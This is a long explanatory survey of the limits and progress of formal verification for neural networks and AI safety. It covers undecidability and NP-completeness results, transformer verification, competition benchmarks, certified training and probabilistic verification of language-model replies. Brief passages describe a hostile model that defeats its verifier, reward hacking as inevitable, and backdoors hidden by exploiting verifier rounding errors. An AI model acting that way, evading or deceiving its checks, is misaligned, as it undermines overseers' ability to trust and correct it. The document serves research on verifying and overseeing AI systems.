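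*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) applied the halting argument to AI, replacing the missile with a command that harms humans. It concluded that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because its keepers would have to decide in advance whether running it will hurt anyone.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, even though they assume that the specification problem is solved. They suppose that people have written a perfect "judge", a program that approves or rejects each output of an AI model. Whether an arbitrary model will always satisfy the judge is still undecidable. In their version of the argument, a hostile model contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on itself, and misbehaves if the verifier approves.

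### Why one system can still have a proof

These results don't stop anyone from proving that a particular system is safe. A program that only prints "no" has a one-line proof, and the Fermat agent has a very long one. It is also possible to prove whether particular machines will ever stop, although the problem is undecidable in general. Alfonseca and colleagues report that nobody had settled the question for about 40 very simple abstract computers with only five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

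A verifier can also get around the theorem by sometimes answering "don't know". The halting argument shows that no verifier can always reach a verdict, never approve a dangerous program and never reject a safe one. A sound verifier never approves a dangerous program, but it rejects some safe ones. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed hardware works this way, since it would run only programs that come with a proof, so the halting argument does not rule it out.

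Every sound verifier fails to approve some safe programs, however long it runs. Simulating a dangerous program will eventually expose it, when it commits the forbidden act. If a sound verifier also eventually approved every safe program, running the two procedures side by side would correctly classify every program as safe or dangerous, which is impossible.

This limitation is a problem only if useful AI systems are among the programs that verifiers reject. Alfonseca and colleagues think they would be. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as train schedulers. But they argue that a superintelligence would need a fully general programming language and the state of the whole world as its input, so a superintelligence restricted enough to verify would be useless.

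That part of their case is an unproved opinion, and it is too sweeping. Engineers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, never lets a program change memory it has no permission to change. The proof holds for every program seL4 could run, and the engineers did not have to predict what any of those programs would do. But memory is much easier to fence off than the physical world, and a comparable proof about harm to people would need a world model.

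Melo and colleagues take their theorem as a reason to build systems from components that provably have the desired property, combined only in ways that preserve it. This method yields an unlimited number of provably aligned systems. They also describe a filter in which a judge checks each output and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. The filtered system satisfies the judge whatever network it contains. The filter is a simple form of ARIA's gatekeeper, and it has the same weakness, since the difficulty now lies entirely in writing the judge.

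The filter also needs a network that always finishes. An ordinary network does, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input, but an agent that calls the network in a loop might never finish. Melo and colleagues would therefore add a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps.

For systems that always stop, undecidability is no longer the obstacle, because a verifier could in principle try all 2^*L* inputs of *L* bits. The obstacle is then the amount of computation required, which a different group of theorems covers.

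### Checking a neural network is NP-complete

A typical verification problem is to determine whether any allowed input makes a network produce a forbidden output. Many networks are built from the operation max(0, x), called ReLU, and for them this problem is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed solution can be checked fast, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, but a fast method for finding solutions would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that people have failed to solve quickly. Computer scientists write P for the problems with a fast method and NP for those whose solutions are fast to check.

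Guy Katz and colleagues published the result in 2017, but their proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and gave a fuller account in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, a player gets a list of clauses such as "*X* or *Y* or not *Z*" and has to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. This puzzle is NP-complete. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A clause with the inputs *a*, *b* and *c* then becomes a small piece of network that computes

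1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*).

For inputs of 0 or 1, the piece outputs 1 exactly when at least one input is 1, as the clause requires. If all three inputs are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the piece outputs 0. Otherwise, the number inside the brackets is zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the piece outputs 1. For "not *a*", the builder uses 1 − *a*.

Sälzer and Lange give an example with three clauses:

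- *X*₀ or *X*₁ or *X*₂
- not *X*₀ or *X*₁ or not *X*₂
- not *X*₁ or *X*₂ or *X*₃

The network adds the outputs of the three pieces, and the total is 3 exactly when every clause holds. Setting *X*₁ and *X*₂ to 1 and the others to 0 satisfies every clause. A verifier that can always determine whether the total can reach the number of clauses can therefore solve any such puzzle, even one with thousands of clauses.

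Networks also accept inputs such as 0.5, so the builder needs a piece that detects anything other than 0 and 1. The small example network max(0, 2*x* − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2*x*) would work, because for inputs from 0 to 1, its output equals 1 only at 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange use the same function, halved and shifted. Katz and colleagues' original piece did not work because it failed to detect some fractions.

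The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each one is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it outputs 0. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the problem becomes a set of linear inequalities, which computers solve quickly. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

Simplifying the network does not help much. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for networks with a single hidden layer, and also for networks whose weights take only three different values. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result to networks that take a single number between 0 and 1 as input and have only four units in each layer.

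*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that the opposite question, whether a network behaves correctly on *every* allowed input, is coNP-complete. This matters for the plan to have an untrusted AI write proofs and a small program check them. A single bad input is enough to show that a network is unsafe. But unless NP equals coNP, which few experts expect, some safe networks have no reasonably short proof of safety in any formal system, so even a superintelligent AI could not write one.

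*Iterated Narrow Networks* also covers a small network that runs repeatedly on its own output, much as an agent does. Estimating its worst output even roughly is NP-hard if the number of steps is modest, far harder if it can be exponentially large, and undecidable if there is no limit. Limiting the steps with Melo and colleagues' counter therefore helps, but the problem becomes much easier only if the limit is low.

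### Hard cases and typical cases

NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and typical cases can be much easier. Programs called SAT solvers tackle the same kind of logic puzzle that the proof uses. Chip designers routinely run them on formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables or more, and often get an answer within minutes. These formulas are highly structured because they describe circuits that engineers designed in parts. When a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the choices that caused it and avoids that combination from then on.

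The same solvers fail on some small puzzles, such as whether 51 pigeons can fit into 50 holes with no more than one in each. They obviously can't, but in 1985 Armin Haken proved that the standard form of reasoning in these solvers needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of holes. When a solver does succeed, the proof can be unwieldy. In 2016 three computer scientists used a solver to settle an open question about colouring whole numbers, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes.

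NP-completeness does not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that the hardness survives random changes to the weights, which makes it less plausible that hard networks need weights too finely tuned for real training to produce. But a trained network is not a logic puzzle with noise added, and it could still be easier to verify than the worst case. The past performance of practical verifiers is better evidence on this than any of these theorems. Developers can also choose designs that are easier to verify.

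The typical case is less reassuring when someone may have deliberately made the network hard to check. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are flaws that no efficient test can detect.

### How length and precision affect transformers

Most large language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text can draw information from the others through a mechanism called attention. Encoders are transformers that read a text and return a verdict but do not generate text. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether an algorithm can determine if any text would make a given encoder answer yes. The answer depends on how long the text may be and how precisely the encoder calculates.

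If the text can be any length, the problem of whether an encoder ever answers yes is undecidable. Sälzer and colleagues prove this using a tiling puzzle that specifies a set of tiles, which tiles may lie next to each other, and the first and last tiles. The floor is a staircase, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. No algorithm can decide, for every such puzzle, whether a valid floor exists. For any puzzle, they construct an encoder that reads a list of tiles and answers yes exactly when the list describes a valid floor. An algorithm that could tell whether an encoder ever answers yes would therefore solve the tiling problem.

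The result still holds if the precision of the calculation grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. But it assumes "hardmax" attention, in which each position takes information only from the positions that match it best. Real models usually use softmax attention, which blends information from many positions, and Sälzer and colleagues leave that case open.

Limiting the text's length makes the problem decidable. The problem is then NP-complete if running time is measured against the limit itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is measured against the number of digits needed to write the limit. Even checking a solution to a NEXPTIME problem can take exponential time. Fixed precision, which all real computers have, also makes the problem decidable, for texts of any length. But the problem is still NEXPTIME-hard, so no fast general method exists, and this doesn't depend on any unproved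 assumption.

In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) found even higher computational complexity for a different class of fixed-precision transformers. They proved that it is intractable to decide whether such a transformer accepts even one text, or whether two of them accept the same texts. This is because a small transformer can encode a rule that an older type of network would have to be exponentially larger to express.

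A deployed chatbot has a length limit and fixed precision, so undecidability does not apply to a single answer. But if prompts can contain up to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts, which is too many to check one by one.

These theorems all cover automatic methods that never make a mistake and always reach a verdict. Sälzer and colleagues point out that methods which sometimes fail to reach a verdict remain possible. Researchers have not explored such methods much for transformers; *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions "only a few works" on verifying these networks.

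### Limits on alignment itself

The theorems above take the specification as given. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) analyzes how much communication people and AI systems would need to agree on what they want. In the model, *N* agents, some human and some artificial, each have their own estimates for *M* objectives. They exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates for every objective differ by at most *ε*.

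Nayebi argues that in the worst case they must exchange at least about

*M* · *N*² · log(1/*ε*)

bits, however intelligent they are. In the example behind this bound, each agent holds a private number and everyone has to agree on the total. Two agents need about log(1/*ε*) bits to agree, and Nayebi adds up that cost over all pairs of agents and all objectives.

The *N*² looks too high, because one message can serve many pairs of agents. Each agent could send a rounded number to a coordinator, which adds them up and sends back the total. That takes only about *N* · log(*N*/*ε*) bits for each objective. The total number of bits still rises with the number of objectives and agents, so the main conclusion holds in a weaker form.

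Even the original formula gives a modest bound in many cases. For one person, one AI, a million objectives and an *ε* of one in a thousand, the bound is about 40 million bits, or five megabytes. It becomes prohibitive only when the number of objectives or agents is astronomically large, which is why Nayebi calls encoding "all human values" intractable and recommends choosing a few objectives.

The paper also estimates how long agents with limited computing power would need to agree. One example has one person, one AI and a single objective with only one possible state, so there is nothing to disagree about. The formula gives about 10 to the power of 26 billion steps. This is an upper limit for one method, in which the agents also have to imitate perfect reasoners, so it is poor evidence that agreement is hard.

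Nayebi's point about rare events is more useful. If a harmful situation comes up once in ten million cases, a million random samples will miss it about 90% of the time. A system trained on those samples can score well and still fail when the situation arises. Nayebi concludes that "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing what people wanted, is inevitable somewhere when the number of possible situations is large. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the most dangerous situations.

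In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that employees who are paid for measurable results neglect the parts of their job that are hard to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that AI systems trained on a score will do the same.

A proof would cover the rare situations that samples miss, but a system could still neglect whatever the specification leaves out.

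### Why the 2026 refutations leave these theorems standing

AI has recently overturned some long-held beliefs about which problems are hard, so it is reasonable to ask whether the theorems above could be overturned too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard hypotheses. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm and checked the main results in Lean, and the two authors simplified and strengthened the algorithm.

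The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and the hypothesis was that no algorithm could lower the exponent. The new algorithm takes about *n*^1.9992. For the problem of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* points on a map, the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995. The immediate savings are tiny, about 1% of the steps in 3SUM for a million numbers, ignoring constant factors.

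Both hypotheses were conjectures about the fastest possible running time for problems that computers already solve fairly quickly. Researchers relied on them because decades of effort had failed to produce algorithms faster than the textbook ones. The undecidability of the halting problem is a theorem whose proof assumes nothing about how hard any problem is, so no algorithm can refute it.

The NP-completeness of network verification is a theorem as well. It means that a fast method for verifying networks would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that no such method exists (P ≠ NP). If that belief is false, the theorem still holds, and a fast method for verifying networks does exist. Alman and Vassilevska Williams make the same point about their own field, where the links that researchers had built between problems to show that they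 were hard turned one new algorithm into faster algorithms for many of them.

OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis comes closer, because that hypothesis was about 3-SAT itself. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of letters. But time can grow more slowly than that and still faster than any fixed power of the number of letters, so the refutation does not show that P = NP. It also might not speed up network verification, because translating a network into a logic puzzle can make the problem much larger.

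Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that P versus NP is still open and that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. After AI systems proved an algebraic version of P ≠ NP in November, Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP itself was not far off. Such a proof would confirm that no method can verify every network both exactly and fast. A proof that P = NP might not help in practice, since the algorithm could be too slow to use. Neither result would supply a specification or a world model.

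| Result | What it forbids | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Halting problem and Rice's theorem | A test that gives the right verdict on every program | A proof about one system, a verifier that sometimes answers "don't know", or a filter on outputs |
| NP-completeness for ReLU networks | If P ≠ NP, a method that is exact and fast for every network | Fast exact answers for many networks, and designs that are easier to verify |
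| coNP-completeness of "correct on every input" | If NP ≠ coNP, short proofs for all safe networks | Short proofs for some safe networks |
| Networks that run in a loop with no step limit | A method that always finds the worst output, even roughly | Exact answers when the number of steps has a limit, sometimes at great cost |
| Hardmax transformers that read texts of any length | An exact automatic method that works for all of them | Exact methods once length or precision is fixed, and incomplete methods in any case |
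| Fixed-precision transformers that read texts of any length | A method that is exact and fast for all of them | Slow exact methods, and fast ones that sometimes fail to reach a verdict |
| Nayebi's limits on alignment | Cheap agreement on an astronomical number of objectives, or catching every rare failure by sampling | Agreement on a few objectives, with oversight aimed at the most dangerous situations |

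## What has formal verification of neural networks achieved?

Automatic verifiers can now answer in seconds some questions about small networks that took hours in 2017. They have also proved a few narrow properties of a network with 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Almost all of these proofs concern either networks with a handful of inputs or tiny changes to a single image.

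### How a verifier avoids checking every input

Most verifiers start with *bound propagation*. The verifier takes the range of allowed inputs and works out, layer by layer, a range that is sure to contain each number inside the network. Suppose a network computes

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

for *x* between −1 and 1. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. The true range is only 0 to 1, because *x* and −*x* cannot both be positive. The interval method misses this because it treats the two ReLUs as if they were unrelated. Its answer is sound but too loose to prove, for example, that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

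*Branch-and-bound* fixes this by splitting the problem into cases. If *x* is at least 0, the first ReLU outputs *x* and the second outputs 0, so *y* lies between 0 and 1. If *x* is at most 0, the roles swap and the range is the same. The two cases cover every input, so the verifier has found the true range.

Each split normally fixes one ReLU as on or off. In the worst case, a verifier has to split on every ReLU, and each split doubles the number of cases. Ten ReLUs give 1,024 cases, and 20 give about a million.

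Better bounds make many splits unnecessary. A method called CROWN uses straight lines instead of fixed ranges. If the input *z* to a ReLU lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, the output never rises above the line

*u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

In the example, this gives ReLU(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, the *x* terms cancel, so *y* is at most 1, and no splitting is needed.

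Lines do not always give a tight enough bound. For example, the largest possible output of ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, is 2, but intervals give a limit of 4 and lines give 3. If the verifier splits on whether *x*₁ + *x*₂ is negative, lines give a limit of 2 for the negative half with no further splitting. The other half needs one more split, on *x*₁ − *x*₂, so the verifier checks three cases instead of all four combinations of signs. In a large network, a tight bound near the start of the search can rule out a vast number of cases that a loose bound would leave to be checked.

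### From Reluplex to α,β-CROWN

The best-known early success is *Reluplex* (2017), the paper by Guy Katz and colleagues that also contained the flawed proof of NP-completeness. They verified networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system originally used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers had trained 45 small networks that could replace the table and took up less than three megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which describe the other aircraft's position and heading and both aircraft's speeds. Its five outputs score the options of turning weakly or strongly to either side, or doing nothing. Testers had run an earlier version of the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those could not rule out a bad instruction between the tested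 points.

Katz's team wrote ten properties, one of which required a strong right turn when another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. Some properties applied to many of the networks, which made 171 cases to check. Reluplex proved the property in 130 cases, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. The solved cases took about ten days of computing in total, including one proof that took 50 hours. The longest chain of nested splits was always far shorter than 300, so the search avoided most of the 2³⁰⁰ patterns.

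All but one of the counterexamples concerned the same property, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. So one of the ten properties was misspecified, even though the networks had only five inputs and the people writing the properties knew the system well. The remaining counterexample was a real discrepancy with the lookup table, which retraining was meant to fix. The proofs did not establish that aircraft following the advice would avoid each other. That would have required a world model of how both aircraft move, and the team left it for later.

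Verifiers are now much faster. Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours per network for its first property and failed on four networks. In 2025 a newer verifier, α,β-CROWN, typically took about eight seconds, including about six to start up. Better hardware accounts for some of the difference. This verification is now routine enough that MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, offers it as a worked example for its commercial software in *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

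*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the main advance. Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers relied on linear programming, a general method for optimising under linear constraints, which was accurate but slow and hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs). Bound propagation ran well on GPUs but could not take the splits into account. After a split had established that *x*₁ + *x*₂ was positive, for example, the method could not use that fact when it bounded the other ReLUs. Wang and colleagues added an adjustable penalty for each split. Any penalty of zero or more gives a valid bound, so the computer can search for the tightest bound without risking soundness.

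The new verifier was tested on three networks that sort small colour pictures into ten classes, with 100 questions for each network and a limit of one hour per question. On one network, it averaged two minutes per question and failed on 3%, while an older verifier averaged about 39 minutes and failed on 36%. The new verifier was faster even though it examined about 200 times as many cases, because it checked each one very quickly.

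Extra computing time helped much less. The new verifier solved over 90% of the questions within ten seconds on all three networks, so the rest of the hour added less than ten percentage points. This is expected, since every split can double the work. During a pause, buying more computers would probably achieve less than finding tighter bounds, which is a mathematical problem. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) tightens bounds by cutting away parts of the input range that the verifier has already dealt with, and α,β-CROWN now includes this method.

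### The 2025 competition

Researchers have compared their tools since 2020 at an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Its sixth edition took place in July 2025. The organisers set the seventh for 24–25 July 2026 in Lisbon and planned to follow similar procedures (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks, each of which at least half of the entrants had voted for, and nine extended ones. Each team chose one of three cloud computers of equal cost, two of which had a GPU. The benchmarks' designers set a time limit for each question, often around 100 seconds, and the limits within a benchmark could total at most six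 hours. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and scored zero if it gave no answer.

| Tool | Place | Regular questions solved, of 2,699 | Answers counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,575 (95%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 2,425 (90%) | 17 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,090 (77%) | 2 |
| CORA | 4 | 1,854 (69%) | 20 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,082 (40%) | 19 |
| nnenum | 6 | 1,596 (59%) | 0 |
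| SobolBox | 7 | 1,057 (39%) | 437 |

The places in the table come from the organisers' strict check of counterexamples, and the other columns come from their looser check, which allowed rounding differences of up to one in a million.

The winner's 95% falls to 92% without one benchmark of very small networks, which supplied 1,080 of the questions. On the extended benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved 606 of 749 questions, or 81%. A question also counts as solved when the tool finds a counterexample, which shows that the network is not safe. Counterexamples made up 1,082 of the winner's 2,575 answers.

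The results for small control systems were the most encouraging. One benchmark tested whether a safety rule held in *every* state a simple machine could be in, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 questions. It also settled all 80 questions about the stability of a small drone's controller. These proofs do include a world model, though the drone's is another small network trained to imitate how the drone moves.

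Another benchmark resembles the electricity-grid example from Dalrymple's framework. A network predicts how to run a set of power stations, and the verifier checks whether the plan could violate the limits on voltage or on the power in each line by more than a permitted amount. α,β-CROWN proved 58 of the 69 properties and found counterexamples to five more. The designers had adjusted the permitted amount according to whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample, but engineers running a real grid would have to base it on what the grid can withstand.

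The benchmark with 1,080 questions shows how awkward it is to write specifications for language. It tests two tiny filters, one of which detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate program turns each sentence into a point described by 30 numbers, and the designers drew a box around the points for several rewordings of that sentence. The filter had to classify every point in the box correctly, and it failed in 647 cases. Some of those points may not correspond to any sentence, so the result could exaggerate the problem. But a user might also choose a rewording that falls outside the box, which the proof would not cover.

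The largest network was VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about it, 17 of them with a proof. But it could not settle 75 of the 200 questions about two transformers that classify images, even though the larger one has only 76,000 parameters. These transformers label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN also failed to settle 71 of 200 questions about two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

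Those harder benchmarks excluded questions that simpler methods could answer, while some of the VGG-16 questions let only one pixel change. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how many ReLUs the allowed changes can switch on or off and how well straight lines fit the network's other operations. Straight lines fit a transformer's attention mechanism badly because it multiplies varying quantities together.

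### Wrong answers and rounding errors

SobolBox, the tool that worked most like ordinary testing, made by far the most mistakes. It samples many inputs, looks for the worst output near them and passes the network if it finds no violation. On the sentence filters, 403 of its 1,031 answers counted as wrong. The filters have only about 4,000 parameters each, which shows how much sampling can miss even in small networks.

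Tools designed to give proofs also made mistakes. One benchmark contained 50 false properties with well-hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. Both tools earned points for these false proofs under the strict check. NNV gave 19 wrong answers on one set of image classifiers, possibly because it includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

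Rounding is a more basic problem. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples broke the specification on one computer but not on another, because the two had rounded numbers differently. The standard 32-bit format for numbers cannot represent every whole number above 16,777,216. A computer that uses it to calculate

*c* = (1 + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

rounds the sum in brackets down to 16,777,216 and gets 0, although the exact answer is 1. Now suppose that a network contains ReLU(1 − *c*) and gives a forbidden output whenever this is positive. In exact arithmetic it is always 0, so a verifier can correctly prove that the network is safe. On the real chip it is 1, and the network gives the forbidden output. Reordering the calculation would remove the error, but different chips may add the same numbers in different orders.

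In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found slightly altered pictures that an image classifier got wrong, although a verifier had declared the classifier robust to such changes. In the same year Dániel Zombori and colleagues showed that someone could exploit this kind of verifier error to hide a backdoor in a network, which matters for any plan to verify networks that an untrusted AI has built.

The verifier's calculations can also go wrong. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It tracked the accumulated error, but *Reluplex* states that this does not guarantee soundness. PyRAT addresses the problem by allowing for rounding in its bounds, and the competition's organisers would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that another program can check. This is careful engineering with a clear goal, so it could plausibly be finished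 during a pause of a year or two.

### Networks trained to be verifiable

Instead of verifying whatever network ordinary training happens to produce, developers can train one that is easy to verify. In *certified training*, the computer uses bound propagation to estimate the worst penalty that any allowed change to a training picture could cause. It then adjusts the weights to reduce a mixture:

*κ* × ordinary penalty + (1 − *κ*) × worst-case penalty.

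A *κ* near 1 favours ordinary accuracy, while a *κ* near 0 favours provable robustness. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures for which a verifier can prove that the network gives the right label throughout the allowed range.

Robust networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones. In 2024, Alessandro De Palma and colleagues reported some of the best results, on the same kind of small colour pictures that Wang's team used. When each colour value could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, their network had a certified accuracy of about 63% and an ordinary accuracy of about 80%. With changes of up to 8 steps, which are still hard for a person to notice, these fell to about 35% and 53%. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of such pictures correctly.

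Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found better settings for most of these methods by tuning them systematically. They also found that earlier papers had overstated the field's progress, especially for larger changes, because researchers had often compared new methods with poorly tuned older ones.

Another approach limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes. Every layer is built so that it never increases the distance between two inputs, so changing a picture by a distance *ε* changes each output score by at most *ε*. If the winning label leads the next one by more than 2*ε*, no change of that size can alter the answer. The proof takes one subtraction, however large the network is. *LipNeXt* (2026) uses this approach for image classifiers with more than a billion parameters, and the larger models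 did better. It improved on earlier work by 8% for the largest change it considers, a distance of 1.

That distance is small. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing one colour value of one pixel from the minimum to the maximum uses all of it. If the change is spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel picture, each colour value can change by less than 1/255.

*Randomized smoothing* works with almost any classifier because it does not look inside. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies them all and takes the most common label. If that label wins with probability *p*, and *σ* is the strength of the noise, then no change smaller than

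*σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the distance is about 1.16. Nobody can calculate *p* exactly, so the method estimates it from samples and accepts a small risk that the guarantee is wrong. When Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter introduced this version in 2019, they used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture.

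In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues added a second network to remove the noise before classification. They certified 71% of photographs in a standard test against changes of up to 0.5, using a classifier that gets about 88% right without noise. This kind of guarantee now reduces accuracy much less than it used to, though each answer still requires a lot of computing.

All three techniques depend on the same easy specification, that a small change to the input should not change the label. They avoid the exponential search by building robustness into the system.

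### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

In 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched Assured Autonomy, a larger attempt to apply such methods to real machines. The program aimed to provide continual assurance that vehicles and aircraft with learned components were safe. Engineers would prove what they could during design. Monitors would check the machine in operation, and the written argument for its safety would change as new evidence came in.

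The programme funded several verification tools, including NNV. One of its main test cases was a Boeing system that uses a camera and a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft near the centre line. Researchers added monitors that could stop the aircraft if the network's output seemed unreliable. The programme produced useful tools and demonstrations, but no general way to certify vehicles that rely on machine learning.

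The world-model problem also arises in research on taxiing aircraft, because no formula describes every realistic picture of a taxiway. One VNN-COMP benchmark avoids the need for a formula by putting a picture-generating network in front of the one that steers. The combined network has just four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. α,β-CROWN settled all 60 questions about it, but those proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce. The generator is a learned world model that nobody can interpret, which puts it at level 1 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of 0 to 5.

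### Have verifiers kept up with frontier models?

| Year | Network | Parameters | What researchers proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ACAS Xu | About 13,000 in each network | The advice follows a stated rule across a whole range of flight situations |
| 2025 | Small image transformers | Up to 76,000 | The label of one picture survives changes of 1 step in 255 |
| 2025 | VGG-16 | 138 million | The label of one picture survives small changes to between one pixel and all of them |
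| 2026 | *LipNeXt* | More than a billion | The label of one picture survives small changes, in a network built for such proofs |

Verifiers have kept up surprisingly well with the growth in models' parameter counts. In 2017, the largest version of the original transformer had about 213 million parameters, roughly 16,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. AI companies now rarely publish the size of their leading models, but Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025 with public weights, has about a trillion parameters. This is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16, so the gap has narrowed.

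The comparison is misleading because the statements became weaker as the networks grew. A single ACAS Xu proof covers every situation in which, say, another aircraft is directly ahead, while a VGG-16 proof covers one photograph and its near-copies. The image transformers are a better comparison because they are built the same way as frontier models. The best verifier in the competition could not settle more than a third of the questions about those two small networks in the time allowed, and Kimi K2 has about 13 million times as many parameters as the larger one.

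## Can verification reach large language models?

Researchers can now prove limits on how often a model with tens of billions of parameters gives a certain kind of short answer to a single prompt. Nobody has proved anything comparable about long answers, or about every prompt a user might type.

An image classifier gives each picture one label, whereas a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The program around the model picks a token at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁶⁰ possible replies of 32 tokens. Size is also an obstacle for classical verifiers, because their bounds usually get looser as the network gets deeper. No one has an exact definition of a harmful answer, so researchers have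 to use an automatic check instead, such as a program that scores text for toxicity.

### Adding up the likely answers

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of size in *BEAVER* by not looking inside the network. They fix the prompt, so there is no range of inputs to follow, and use the model only for its next-token probabilities. Their verifier, also called BEAVER, builds a tree of partial replies and multiplies the token probabilities in each one to get its overall probability.

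At every step, BEAVER takes the most likely piece of the tree that it has not yet resolved. If that piece is an unfinished reply, one run of the model gives the probabilities of all its possible next tokens. If it is a finished reply, the automatic check passes or fails it. At any moment,

total passed ≤ P(the reply passes) ≤ 1 − total failed,

and the gap between the two limits is the probability of everything still unexplored.

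Suppose a model must not reveal the password "tulip", so the check fails any reply that contains it. In this example, with invented probabilities, the model's first run gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Tulip" 0.3, while thousands of other words share the remaining 0.1. BEAVER follows "Sorry" first, and a second run gives a probability of 0.9 that the reply ends there. The complete reply "Sorry" therefore has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and it passes. The third run follows "Tulip" and gives a probability of 0.8 that the reply ends there, so the complete reply "Tulip" has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and it fails.

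| Model runs | Passed | Failed | Unexplored | Limits on the chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.54 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.54 to 0.76 |

Any reply that begins with "Tulip" contains the password, so BEAVER can count the other 0.06 as failed too, which lowers the upper limit to 0.70. Someone who sampled complete replies at random would get "Sorry" more than half the time and learn nothing from the repeats. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration resolves every sequence above a chosen probability in fewer runs.

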